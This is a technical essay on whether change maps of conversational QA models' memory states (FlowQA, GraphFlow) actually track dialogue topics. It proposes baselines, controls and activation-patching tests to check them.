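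The alternative is to highlight the $k$ words that changed most. This works whatever the typical score is, but it always highlights $k$ words, even when the questioner has repeated a question and almost nothing has changed. On an average CoQA passage, highlighting the top 5% marks about 14 words at every turn.

Shading words by degree avoids a cut-off but requires a scale. Suppose the largest change is 0.7 at one turn and 0.05 at the next. If the darkest shade stands for the largest change within each turn, the changes will look equally large in both maps. If it stands for the largest change in the whole dialogue, the second map will be almost white. Scaling within each turn shows which words changed most, while scaling across the dialogue shows at which turns the change was greatest. Huang and colleagues report widespread change between the first two questions, which could use up most of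 a dialogue-wide scale. Leaving that transition out when setting the scale, and saying so, would fix this.

### Why the score has no sign

Swapping $u$ and $v$ changes neither their cosine similarity nor their distance. A word whose state moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) as the conversation takes up its subject gets a score of 0.6. A word whose state moves back as the conversation drops its subject also gets 0.6, so the two look the same on the map.

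Huang and colleagues interpret the highlighted words as the model's guess at the current topic and related information. This interpretation would be safe only if words changed a lot when their subject came up and very little when it went away. Chen and colleagues suspect that text relevant to the previous question becomes less important as text relevant to the new one becomes more important, so that both regions change the most. If they are right, a map drawn at a topic shift shows the old topic and the new one together.

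Subtracting one state from the other keeps more of the information. *FlowDelta* (Yeh and Chen, 2019) modifies FlowQA to do this subtraction as part of its own computation. When it updates a word's memory at turn $k$, the recurrent unit also receives the difference between the word's two previous states, $h_{k-1} - h_{k-2}$. Yeh and Chen reasoned that if the last two questions concern one event and the question before them concerned another, the states of the words describing the new event will have changed, and the difference will direct the model to those words. Change maps rely on the same assumption.

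On CoQA's development questions, the version with the difference scored 77.6 F1, compared with 76.7 for their own run of FlowQA. A version with the element-by-element product $h_{k-1} * h_{k-2}$, whose entries add up to the numerator of cosine similarity, scored 77.2. FlowQA's scores vary enough between training runs that the gap between difference and product may be due to chance. The gain over FlowQA is more convincing and suggests that the change between turns contains something useful to the model, though it doesn't show that the words that change most are the useful ones.

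Each of the 125 numbers in a difference has a sign, but no single number has a known meaning, so a reader can't tell from the signs whether the model is starting or ceasing to use a region. One way to find out would be to train a simple classifier, using CoQA's highlighted support text, to predict from a word's state whether the word belongs to the support for the current question. The map could then use one colour where the classifier's score rises and another where it falls.

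### Baselines for ordinary change

Every new question alters the inputs of every passage word, so some change is normal even on turns where the subject stays the same. A change of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how much a word changes on those turns.

The simplest baseline is to ask the previous question again. Because the wording is identical, any change comes from the answer mark moving and the recurrent unit running for another step. Rewording the question, for example from "What did he feel?" to "What were his feelings?", adds the effect of different words with the same meaning. Both tests are slightly artificial, since people rarely repeat a question straight after getting an answer, and a model may handle such a dialogue oddly.

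To apply the baseline to turn $i$, a researcher would keep the dialogue up to turn $i-1$ exactly as it was, and replace the next question with, say, 20 rewordings of the previous one. This gives an average change $\mu_{i,j}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{i,j}$ for each word. The map would then show how unusual the real change is:

$$z_{i,j} = \frac{d_{i,j} - \mu_{i,j}}{\sigma_{i,j}}.$$

Suppose "with" changes by 0.30 at the real question, but changes by 0.28 on average when the question is only reworded, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its adjusted score is only 0.4. If "girl" changes by 0.20, against an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, its adjusted score is 5. "Girl" therefore ranks above "with" on the adjusted map, but below it on the unadjusted one. The comparison also removes most of the effect of the answer mark, because the mark moves to the same words whether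 the next question is real or reworded.

Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of baseline in their study of negation. They kept the English source sentences the same and changed only the language the model translated them into, which should have little effect on how it represents "not". The resulting vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.99 or higher. The scores of roughly 0.65 between source languages therefore reflect a real difference, even though Nguyen and colleagues emphasise how much the languages share.

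Unrelated words provide a reference point at the other end of the scale. In layer 11 of XLNet, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity of 0.981 between randomly chosen words. If a word's states in that layer had a similarity of 0.98 between two turns, the word would look almost unchanged, but its two states would be about as different as those of two words picked at random.

### Showing the whole dialogue in one grid

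A separate map for each turn makes patterns over time hard to see and lets an author choose which turns to print. Huang and colleagues show seven transitions from a dialogue with at least 19 questions. A single grid can hold all the transitions, with a row for each passage word, a column for each pair of consecutive turns, and shading to show the amount of change. An average CoQA dialogue would need 271 rows and 14 columns, or about 3,800 cells, which fits on a page.

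Furuya and Tanimura draw similar grids for language models, with generated tokens along one side and layers along the other. The models' solutions differ in length, so the researchers have to stretch or compress each one to a common scale before averaging. A change map for a single dialogue doesn't need this rescaling, because the passage has the same words at every turn.

In such a grid, a dark row would show a word whose state changes at every turn, and a dark column would show a turn at which the whole passage changes. A dark diagonal band would mean that change moves through the passage as the dialogue proceeds. The diagonal alone would be weak evidence that the model follows the topic, since questions tend to go through a passage from beginning to end, and the answer marks move with them. Outlining the previous and current answers in each column would let a reader see whether the dark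 cells extend beyond the marked words.

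## What the published maps show and what else could produce them

Both published sets of maps come from CoQA stories. Huang and colleagues drew theirs for a story about Sally, a girl whose summer includes camp and family outings. Chen and colleagues used a story about Billy, who goes to a farm to buy beef and finds the cows covered in brown spots.

### Sally's summer

Between questions 1 and 2, states change across much of the Sally passage, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the model processing the passage for the first time. Later changes are more selective. In their account, these centre on activities between questions 4 and 5, feelings between questions 9 and 10, and family outings between questions 18 and 19. It makes sense for the memory to change in these places if it follows the conversation.

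When the question becomes "With who?", the map highlights the word "with" in several sentences unrelated to the question. This fits less well with the idea that the model has identified which friend or relative the questioner meant, since that would not obviously require changes at "with" elsewhere in the story.

Huang and colleagues make fairly modest claims for these maps. They call the highlighted text the model's guess at the current topic and related information. They also warn that the map is "not attention", so it should not be read as a record of what the model looked at when it chose an answer. Their evidence that the memory works is the drop in F1 when they remove it, not the maps.

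### Billy and the cows

Chen and colleagues print maps for each successive transition up to question 10, so they can't have left out an unfavourable turn in the middle. A footnote to the 2019 version of their paper gives the cut-off as "an attention threshold of 0.3". The name is odd because the map doesn't show attention, and the number is ambiguous. It could mean a cosine similarity below 0.3 or a change above 0.3. A word with a similarity of 0.5 would count as changed only under the second rule.

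In the published maps, the words relevant to the old and new questions reportedly change the most. When the questions about Billy move from "For what?" (his brother's birthday) to "How many cows did he see there?", both the opening sentence about the birthday and the next one about the cows should show large changes.

Chen and colleagues also make the stronger claims that these updates "obviously" make follow-up questions easier to answer, and that the visualisation shows GraphFlow imitating human reasoning better than existing models do. The maps can't support that comparison, because the paper doesn't compare them with maps of the other models on the same dialogue or with any record of how people reasoned about it.

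### The argument behind the maps

Put together, the case for reading a change map as a picture of the model following the topic goes like this:

1. The highlighted words are the ones whose states changed most.
2. Those words are what the conversation is about.
3. The model uses those changes to answer the question.
4. Therefore the map shows how the model follows the topic.

Step 1 is true by construction, given a layer and a measure. Testing step 3 requires experiments that alter the memory and observe the effect on the answer. A reader seems able to check step 2 by eye, by comparing the highlighted words with the questions, and the two papers rely on readers agreeing with this step.

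Yeh and Chen motivate FlowDelta by saying it is unclear whether the change in the states correlates well with the current answer.

"What the conversation is about" could also mean either the words that resemble the latest question or the event that the dialogue has reached, which a follow-up such as "Where?" doesn't mention. Only the second would show a memory following a topic, because any model that reads the question could find similar words without a memory. A map drawn when someone asks explicitly about feelings doesn't distinguish the two, because the question already mentions feelings.

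### Matching words

The highlighted "with" may come from simple word matching. If the previous question didn't contain "with", then "With who?" switches on FlowQA's word-in-question bit for every "with" in the passage, which can change the state at each of those places. This is an inference from how the models work, and neither paper tested it.

The attended question vector contributes to the same effect. FlowQA and GraphFlow both compare a passage word with a question word by multiplying transformed versions of their word vectors. If the two words are identical, the score is the squared length of the transformed vector, which tends to be high. So if a two-word question contains "with", the attended question vector for a "with" in the passage will probably come mostly from the "with" in the question.

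GraphFlow has a similar matching feature, made of three numbers instead of one bit. Billy's dialogue happens to contain several questions whose words also occur in the wrong part of the story:

| New question | Relevant part of the passage | Matching word elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| For what? | his brother's birthday | "for" in the price of the beef |
| Did they have spots? | the cows' brown spots | "spots" on the fence; "they", meaning the chickens |
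| Where? | the meadow where the cows are eating | "where" in Billy's wondering about the fence |
| How did the spots look to him? | the cows' spots, which looked strange | "spots" on the fence; "him" in the sale of the beef |

The words in the right-hand column should be marked along with the relevant ones if word matching drives the map, but should stay mostly unmarked if the memory follows the topic. "Where?" is the clearest case, because its only match in the passage is in the wrong sentence. Chen and colleagues discuss the maps as a whole, not individual words of this kind.

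The step from "Did they have spots?" to "What color?" is useful for the opposite reason. The subject stays the same, but no word of the new question occurs in the passage, so all four occurrences of "spots" stop matching. A map that tracks the topic should be nearly blank here, while one that tracks word matches should highlight "spots" again, for both the cows and the fence.

These predictions are based only on the words of the new question. GraphFlow also puts the previous two turns in front of it, and if the matching feature covers that added text, each matched word stays matched for three turns. GraphFlow's graph also tends to link words with similar input vectors, so a change at the cows' "spots" may spread to the "spots" on the fence within a single turn.

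Matching can't easily explain everything in Sally's maps, because a question about feelings need not contain the feeling words in the story. But the attended question vector also connects related words, so a question containing "feel" could give "sad" a different input from "canoe" even without the memory. This would still be a kind of topic detection, but based only on the current question.

### Moving answer marks

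The marks on earlier answers could also produce a convincing map. In the dialogue about Billy, the questioner moves from "What were they doing?" to "Where?", and the relevant sentence has the cows eating their breakfast in a big grassy meadow. If the model's input marks "eating their breakfast" as the previous answer, the marks are right beside the words that answer "Where?". A BiLSTM then spreads their effect to the neighbouring words, so the map would highlight the right sentence even if the model had ignored the question.

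Consecutive questions are usually about nearby parts of the passage, so a highlight that follows the position of the previous answer will often look like one that follows the topic.

Changes caused by answer marks should follow a different pattern from changes caused by a new topic. GraphFlow marks the last two answers, so the answer to question 4 (six cows) carries a mark at questions 5 and 6 and loses it at question 7. The model's representations of those words might change when the mark is added and again when it is removed, by which time the questioner has moved on to what the cows were doing. A second burst of change at a fixed delay, whatever the new question is, would point to the marks.

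### Why the first map is so full

The widespread change between questions 1 and 2 may result more from how the state is calculated than from what the model reads. A gated recurrent unit normally starts with a state of all zeros, so after question 1 the state has the same direction as that question's proposal. Later states blend the proposals from many questions, so each new proposal changes their direction less.

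Suppose that the gate $z$ is always 0.9 and that each question's proposal $p_t$ has the same length and is at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first two states are then

$$h_1 = 0.1\,p_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.09\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_2,$$

and their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2+1}} \approx 0.67.$$

The similarity is 0.77 and 0.82 for the next two transitions, and it climbs towards 0.90 as the dialogue continues. This calculation does not depend on the content of the questions. With a gate of 0.5, which discards old content faster, the similarity starts at 0.45 and soon settles at 0.50, so the effect is large only when the memory changes slowly.

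The numbers are only illustrative, because trained gates vary and real proposals for one word are not at right angles, since the word and its surroundings stay the same. They are compatible with Huang and colleagues' explanation, which also makes the first transition special. If either account is right, the full map between questions 1 and 2 is not evidence about topics, and a fixed cut-off will tend to highlight fewer words as a dialogue goes on. Starting Sally's dialogue at question 4 would test this. The widespread change should then appear between questions 4 and 5, where the published map highlights activities.

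### Controls that would separate the explanations

The easiest control is to draw the same map with an untrained model, which has the same wiring and inputs but random weights. If "with" stands out there too, training isn't needed to explain it. If the activities, feelings and family outings also stand out, the map depends little on what the model has learned. A different map from the untrained model would be less conclusive, because training may have taught the model to respond strongly to matched words. Word matching would then still explain the trained model's map.

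Another option is to hold the bits fixed. The researcher runs the trained model on "With who?" but feeds it the matching bits from the question before, and then measures how much of the change disappears. The same can be done with the answer marks, alone and in combination. An invented example shows how to read the results for one "with" in an irrelevant sentence:

| Input to the trained model | Change in the state of "with" |
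|---|---|
| New question, new bits, new marks | 0.40 |
| New question, old bits, new marks | 0.25 |
| New question, new bits, old marks | 0.38 |
| New question, old bits, old marks | 0.23 |

Here the bits account for 0.15 of the change and the marks for 0.02, which leaves 0.23 for the attended question vector and the history stored in the memory. This remainder is a problem because the attended vector also responds to the matching word and could largely make up for the missing bit, as it did in DrQA. Freezing the attended vector as well would leave the model's lower layers with almost no information about the new question. The model was also never trained on these mixed combinations of inputs.

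Rewording the question avoids both difficulties. "Who?" means nearly the same as "With who?" but doesn't contain "with". If the highlights on "with" vanish while the rest of the map stays the same, word matching caused them. For Billy's story, "In what place?" could replace "Where?", although it would introduce an "in" that matches other words. Using several rewordings per question would average out such accidental matches. The reverse test is to ask an irrelevant question that contains "with" and see whether the same words are highlighted.

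A cleaner solution for the answer marks is to train the model without them. FlowQA loses only 1.2 points on CoQA that way, so its maps would still come from a model that answers well. Any highlights that remain can't be due to the marks.

The most direct control for the memory is to compare two maps from FlowQA's lowest Integration-Flow layer for the same two turns, one drawn from the BiLSTM's output and the other from the recurrent unit's states. Without answer marks, only the recurrent unit brings history into that layer. If the maps agree, the highlights reflect the difference between the two questions, and calling them a picture of the conversation's history would overstate what they show. If the recurrent unit's map highlights the right event after a vague question such as "What did he feel?" and the BiLSTM's doesn't, that would be good evidence that the memory tracks topics.

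Another dialogue from Huang and colleagues would suit this comparison. The passage is a news story about the singer Susan Boyle performing for the pope. The questioner asks where the pope is flying to, and then "What will Boyle sing?" FlowQA correctly answers "farewell song", while BiDAF++ picks a hymn from earlier in the event. Huang and colleagues explain the success by saying that the states from the previous question point to the end of the event, but they don't show a map. The word "sing" occurs six times in the passage and only once in the final sentence, where the farewell song is. If word matching drives the change, a map should show change at all six places, whereas if their explanation is right, the change should be concentrated at the end. The previous answer, "London", is also in the final sentence, so the test would again need a model without answer marks.

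### Scoring the maps against human labels

Each paper prints maps for one dialogue, which its authors chose, and neither scores the highlights against topic labels. A reader who looks for a connection between highlighted words and a conversation will usually find one. In Yatskar's sample, the questions in a CoQA dialogue covered 63.3% of the passage's sentences, so a sentence highlighted at random would probably be one that somebody asked about. QuAC would be a harder test, because its dialogues covered only 28.4%.

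CoQA's answerers highlighted supporting text, which Reddy and colleagues call the rationale, and these highlights could serve as labels. A simple score is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen word inside the rationale changed more than a randomly chosen word outside it. Chen and colleagues expect the old region to change as well, so it would make sense to score the map twice, against the new rationale alone and against the old and new together.

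The score can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores of simpler maps. One of these would highlight the passage words that occur in the question, another the marked answers, and a third everything within, say, 20 words of the previous answer. The third could score very well because conversations move smoothly through a passage. A change map that scored 0.75 would be unimpressive if this baseline scored 0.78.

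Using questions that share no content words with the rationale can remove part of the word-matching problem. Of the 150 questions that Reddy and colleagues labelled, 29.8% shared at least one content word with the rationale, 43.0% paraphrased it, and 27.2% gave no verbal clue and needed common sense or some presupposition. For example, the answer to "Was he loud and boisterous?" has to come from a sentence about a man putting his feet down as softly as a cat. If a map highlights that sentence, shared content words can't be the reason. A score restricted to the roughly 70% of questions without such overlap would be much more persuasive than one for the whole dataset, though related meanings in the word vectors could still help with the paraphrases.

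Rationales are an imperfect stand-in for topics because they contain what supports one answer. Huang and colleagues claim that the highlights also include related information, so a sensible map could score poorly for highlighting too much. Yatskar's labels track topics more closely. He labelled 722 CoQA questions, of which 21.6%, or about 156, were topic shifts, and 302 QuAC questions, of which about 107 were. If the memory responds to topics, the average change across the passage should be larger at those shifts than at questions that ask for more detail about the same subject. The comparison would have to match turns by their position in the dialogue, because the memory may change more in early turns anyway, and by the number of words the new question shares with the passage. The existing labels are enough to start with and show that the annotation is feasible.

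The best evidence that memory change is related to topics is indirect. Yeh and Chen added a flow memory to BERT, then gave the model the difference between the memory's two previous states. On the development questions, the difference raised F1 from 64.3 to 66.1 on QuAC, but only from 79.2 to 79.4 on CoQA. They connect the larger gain with QuAC's more frequent topic shifts, and such a gain would be expected if the difference signals a change of topic. However, the same modification to FlowQA gained 0.9 points on both datasets. The two datasets also differ in many ways besides topic shifts.

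## Whether the model uses the regions that change

A change map shows the model following the topic only if the model uses the changed states when it answers. The map can't confirm this because it records only how far each state moved. The effect on the answer depends on the layers that read the state afterwards.

Suppose each state has two numbers, and an answer layer turns them into a score for the word. The table shows two words and two possible answer layers.

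| What the answer layer computes | Old state | New state | Cosine similarity | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first number | (1, 0) | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten times the second number | (3, 0) | (3, 0.3) | 0.995 | 0 | 3 |

A change map would highlight the first word, whose change doesn't affect the score, and leave the second word blank, even though its change affects the score a lot.

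More generally, if the answer layer multiplies a state by weights $w$ and adds up the results, replacing the old state $u$ with the new state $v$ changes the score by $w \cdot (v-u)$. The cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$ doesn't depend on $w$. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use "behavioural null-space" for the changes to a state that leave the output unchanged. The first word's change is in this null-space, and a map can't distinguish such changes from those that affect the output.

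A region can also determine the answer while hardly changing. Yeh and Chen include a CoQA dialogue about a news story in which FBI agents search a suspect's home. One sentence says that the search is taking place in the Gaithersburg residence of Gary Giordano, who is being held in an Aruban jail. It answers "Whose house was searched?" and the next question, "In what city?", as well as a later one, "Where is he now?" If the states of that sentence already hold the name and both places after the first question, the model can answer "In what city?" with almost no further change, and the map for that turn would be blank at the sentence that contains the answer.

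In current language models, too, information can be easiest to detect at a layer where changing it has almost no effect. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 dialogues about planning research. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. A simple classifier identified the partner's level of expertise most accurately from the states at layer 8 of 80, with an accuracy of 0.79 against 0.25 for guessing. Okamoto and Sarti then took pairs of dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between the two dialogues' states to the states of one dialogue. They scored how much of this change reached the last layer, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The score was 0.01 for changes at layer 8 and 0.86 for changes at layer 36.

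This result covers one model and a small set of dialogues, and the score comes from a classifier rather than from what the model wrote. Still, it's a reason for caution with FlowQA, which has three memory layers, because the layer with the most convincing map may not be the one that affects the answer.

### Removing parts of the conversation history

Chiang and colleagues took trained models and removed one kind of information about the conversation at a time. They tested FlowQA on both QuAC and CoQA, a BERT-based reader on QuAC, and SDNet on CoQA. SDNet puts earlier questions and answers in front of the new question. The table shows F1 on the development questions, averaged over three training runs.

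| Change at test time | FlowQA, QuAC | BERT, QuAC | FlowQA, CoQA | SDNet, CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 63.6 | 76.9 | 76.4 |
| Previous answers blanked | 60.5 | 52.6 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Answer positions withheld | 48.1 | 54.9 | 76.7 | 73.7 |
| Sentences repeated between answers | 53.3 | 55.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

They blanked the previous answers by replacing their words in the passage with zeros. They also reset FlowQA's memory to zero at those words, since it could have carried the content forward. This is the closest they came to testing a memory region, and the losses of 3.9 and 5.7 points show that the content there matters. But the model could no longer read the blanked words either, so the loss may have come from the missing text instead of the missing memory. They also didn't blank an equal number of other words for comparison.

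They repeated this test on a FlowQA trained without answer marks. On QuAC, its score fell from 59.3 to 55.0, close to the 54.1 of a FlowQA trained with no conversation history. Most of what the model without marks gains from the history on QuAC may therefore come from the words of previous answers. On CoQA, its score fell from 76.8 to 68.2, still well above the 63.4 of a FlowQA trained with no history, so other regions may contribute more there.

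This test withheld the answer positions by switching off the marks in a model trained with them. On CoQA, FlowQA lost only 0.2 points, no more than the variation between training runs. On QuAC, it lost 16.3 points and scored below the version trained with no history. Part of that loss must come from the unfamiliar input, since a FlowQA trained without the marks scores 59.3. A model can learn to manage without the marks, but evidently depends on them if it was trained with them.

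The third test, which Chiang and colleagues call a repeat attack, moves consecutive answers further apart without changing what the passage says. One QuAC passage says that Gary Oldman returned to prominence in the Harry Potter films, then says that he starred in *Batman Begins*. They inserted a second, unmarked copy of the Harry Potter sentence between these two statements. After asking about Oldman's comeback role, the student asks whether the article has any other interesting aspects. FlowQA originally answered with the Batman sentence, but in the altered passage it answered with the Harry Potter sentence, which the conversation had already covered.

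Across QuAC, this attack lowered FlowQA's score by 11.1 points, but it lowered the score of the version trained without marks by only 2.4. FlowQA lost 14.6 points on questions that QuAC labels as follow-ups and 7.2 on the others. This is a bad sign, because follow-ups ought to depend most on understanding the conversation. On CoQA, FlowQA lost about as much with marks (4.9 points) as without them (4.4), so dependence on position doesn't explain the loss there.

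Chiang and colleagues also trained models that received the positions of previous answers but not the text of those answers or the earlier questions. On QuAC, FlowQA trained this way scored 62.4. Position alone accounted for 8.3 of the 10.3 points separating a model with full history from one with none. On CoQA, it accounted for 8.1 of 13.5 points.

They suggest that attending to position helps on QuAC because 11% of its questions amount to "Anything else?" and its pronouns often refer to the same main person throughout. CoQA's answers are shorter, and a single sentence is often enough to find them. When they shuffled the sentences of CoQA passages, a FlowQA without marks still scored 71.7, down from 76.8. The problem extends beyond these models. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) notes a strong local positional bias in many of the field's benchmarks, and *On the Robustness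 of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) found that high benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to other settings.

On QuAC, a map that seems to follow the topic could reflect the model's tendency to choose text near the last answer. That tendency appears much weaker on CoQA, which the published maps come from. On CoQA, FlowQA answers about as well without the answer marks, so any highlights the marks cause are probably changes with little effect on the answer, like the move from (1, 0) to (1, 3).

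### Feeding the change back into the model

Because they doubted that the change in FlowQA's states tracks the current answer, Yeh and Chen built FlowDelta to feed that change back into the model. They also tried other ways of comparing past states, with these results on CoQA's development questions ($h_k$ is a word's state at turn $k$):

| Extra input to the recurrent unit | F1 |
|---|---|
| None (FlowQA) | 76.7 |
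| $h_{k-1} - h_{k-2}$ (FlowDelta) | 77.6 |
| $h_{k-1} * h_{k-2}$ | 77.2 |
| $h_{k-1} - h_{k-3}$ | 76.9 |
| $h_{k-1} - h_{k-2}$ and $h_{k-2} - h_{k-3}$ | 76.7 |

Oddly, the version in the last row gains nothing, even though it receives everything FlowDelta receives plus an older difference. Yeh and Chen conclude that too much history doesn't help, but this result also makes the 0.9-point gain look less secure.

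On SCONE, the dataset of instructions about small artificial worlds, FlowDelta was 0.6 and 0.2 points more accurate than FlowQA in two domains and 0.3 points less accurate in the beaker domain. The workshop version of Yeh and Chen's paper gives higher QuAC scores for their BERT-based model than the revised version does, but the difference input adds 1.8 points in both.

Even a reliable gain from FlowDelta wouldn't validate a map of the original FlowQA, because FlowDelta has different weights, learned in training with the difference as an input. FlowQA's recurrent unit never receives that difference, or any direct copy of the state from two turns back. FlowDelta's improvement shows that a model can learn to use the change, but not whether FlowQA does.

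At turn $k$, FlowDelta receives the change between turns $k-2$ and $k-1$, but the map shows the change between turns $k-1$ and $k$. FlowDelta also receives all 125 signed differences for every word, whereas the map keeps one unsigned number per word and highlights only some of the words. FlowDelta's gain could therefore come from information that the map leaves out.

### Activation patching

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a state is to replace the state and see what happens to the output. This is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

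1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its states. This is the clean run.
2. Give it "The Colosseum is in" and record the answer. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the Colosseum run, but replace one state with the saved state from the Eiffel Tower run.

If the model says "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the replaced state matters to the answer.

The procedure also works in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that putting a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If the answer needs regions A and B together, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either region is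 enough alone, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one has no effect because the other still supplies the information.

Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer patching to zeroing. A well-chosen patch changes only what differs between the two prompts, while zeroing removes everything the state held. Zeroing is less unnatural in FlowQA's memory than elsewhere, because recurrent units normally start at zero. But Chiang and colleagues replaced passage words with zeros, which are unlike any normal input.

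The result also depends on the source of the replacement. Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers in which GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, recalls facts. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's word vectors, the peak effect was two to five times as high as when they swapped in another subject. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it would never normally reach.

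Recent studies have used patching to study what language models store while they reason. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems step by step, then copied single hidden states from the written solution into a run that asked only for the answer. Without a patch, these runs gave the right answer 8.7% of the time. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch produced the right answer.

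That standard is lenient because they tried every token of the solution at about half of the layers. In a follow-up covering 25 tasks, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports that on average 17% of LLaMA's states worked when patched in one at a time. Patching every word of a passage and reporting the best one would be a similarly lenient test of a change map.

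In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) ran the experiment most similar to the one that change maps need. They studied looped Transformers, which run the same layers over their input several times. Each token therefore has a state at every pass, much as a passage word in FlowQA has one at every turn. One model had to follow a chain of relations between entities. When it was about to use a relation, Liang and colleagues replaced that relation token's state with the token's state from two passes later, after the model had used it.

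In a test on chains longer than any in training, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding back the average difference between unused and used states raised it to 93.8%, as high as without interference, while a random change of the same length left it at 9.4%. In this small model, part of the change in a token's state between passes determines what the model does next. This doesn't show whether the same is true of FlowQA, but it does show that the experiment is practical. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tried anything similar on the words in their maps.

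### A test for the highlighted words

Each word's state from the previous turn is a natural replacement for its current state when testing a change map. The test should also cover the next question, because a change in memory may help the model one turn after it happens. In the story of the man and his cat, FlowQA and BiDAF++ first gave different answers at "What did he feel?", one question after the subject had changed.

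The test would go as follows:

1. Run the trained model up to a topic shift at turn $i$, and save the memory at turns $i-1$ and $i$.
2. Draw the change map and fix the set of highlighted words, say the 14 that changed most, before looking at any results.
3. Repeat turn $i$, but overwrite the new state of each highlighted word with its state from turn $i-1$. Let the model answer that question and the next one.
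4. Do the same with 14 randomly chosen words, and repeat this for 100 random sets.
5. Do the same with the words of the correct answers that the map left unhighlighted.
6. Compare the answers with those from the normal run, and repeat the procedure over many dialogues.

Only the 125 numbers from the recurrent unit should change. Each layer also passes 250 other numbers upwards, and leaving those alone keeps this a test of the memory. It would make sense to start with the layer used for the map and then overwrite all three layers, since a later memory might also hold the same information.

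F1 is a poor score for this purpose because it stays the same until the model switches to another answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend comparing the model's scores for two answers. FlowQA assigns each passage word a probability of being the first word of the answer and another of being the last, so the score of an answer $a$ is

$$s(a) = \log P_{\text{first}}(a) + \log P_{\text{last}}(a).$$

For "What did he feel?", the useful quantity is $D = s(\text{rescued each other}) - s(\text{lonely})$. The effect of restoring a set of words $S$ is then

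$$E(S) = \frac{D_{\text{normal}} - D_S}{D_{\text{normal}} - D_{\text{all}}},$$

where $D_{\text{all}}$ is the value after restoring the old state of every passage word. An effect of 1 means that the words in $S$ account for as much as the whole memory change, and 0 means that they account for none of it. The table gives two invented outcomes, both with $D_{\text{normal}} = 4$ and $D_{\text{all}} = -1$.

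| Words restored to the previous turn | $D$ if the map is informative | Effect | $D$ if the map is misleading | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.7 | 0.06 |
| Random | 3.8 | 0.04 | 3.8 | 0.04 |
| Answer words, unhighlighted | 3.0 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

In the first outcome, the highlighted words account for most of the effect of the change. In the second, they matter little more than random words, and the map does not highlight the small changes that matter.

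This test measures only whether the model uses the change in a region. The model might need the sentence about Gary Giordano to answer "In what city?" even if the states for that sentence haven't changed since the previous question, in which case restoring the old states would have no effect. To find out whether the model needs what is stored there, a researcher could replace those states with states for the same words from a run in which all the earlier questions were about something else.

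Running the patch in reverse would show whether the highlighted changes are sufficient to produce the answer. The researcher would restore the old state of every word, then put the new states back only at the highlighted words. If the model again answers "rescued each other", those changes are sufficient, even if other changes would also have produced that answer.

### What could distort the result

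Comparing the highlighted words with random words is unfair because the highlighted words' states moved furthest, so restoring them disturbs the model more. A large enough disturbance could change the answer whatever the states contain. A fairer control would also change the highlighted states by the same distance in random directions. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states used in their successful patches with random vectors of equal length, 20.7% of the patches still gave the right answer.

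Adding up the effects of single words could also give a badly wrong estimate for a whole highlighted region. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a researcher puts a corrupted state into a clean run, the measured effect includes an interaction with the rest of the model. The upper limit on this interaction rises with the distance between the old and new states, so the interaction can be especially large for highlighted words. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 attention heads (the units that carry out attention) damaged the answer less than patching only the 26 that researchers had identified as relevant to the task.

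Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, make a related point. Patching one place at a time generally can't show whether its effect would remain the same after a change elsewhere. For two regions, such as the sentences about the father's death and about the cat, the solution is to run all four combinations and compute

$$D_{\text{both}} - D_{\text{father}} - D_{\text{cat}} + D_{\text{normal}},$$

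where each subscript names the regions restored to their old states. A result near zero means that the effects simply add up. Interactions aren't always large. When Kadu and colleagues made such a check on two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing the first altered the second's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

A memory that mixes rows from two turns might also never occur in a normal dialogue. Grant and colleagues warn that such states can activate pathways the model doesn't otherwise use, giving the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) by planting hidden pathways in four language models. A patched state's distance from natural ones didn't reliably show which patches had worked through those pathways.

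In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to rely on abnormal activity in individual units. But about 30% did in Qwen2.5-7B on a verb-agreement task, when Liu and Chen used an optimised search that had to avoid the directions that normally carry the information. Swapping in a real state from the previous turn involves no such search, so the risk is probably smaller. It would still be worth checking that activity in FlowQA's upper layers stays within its usual range.

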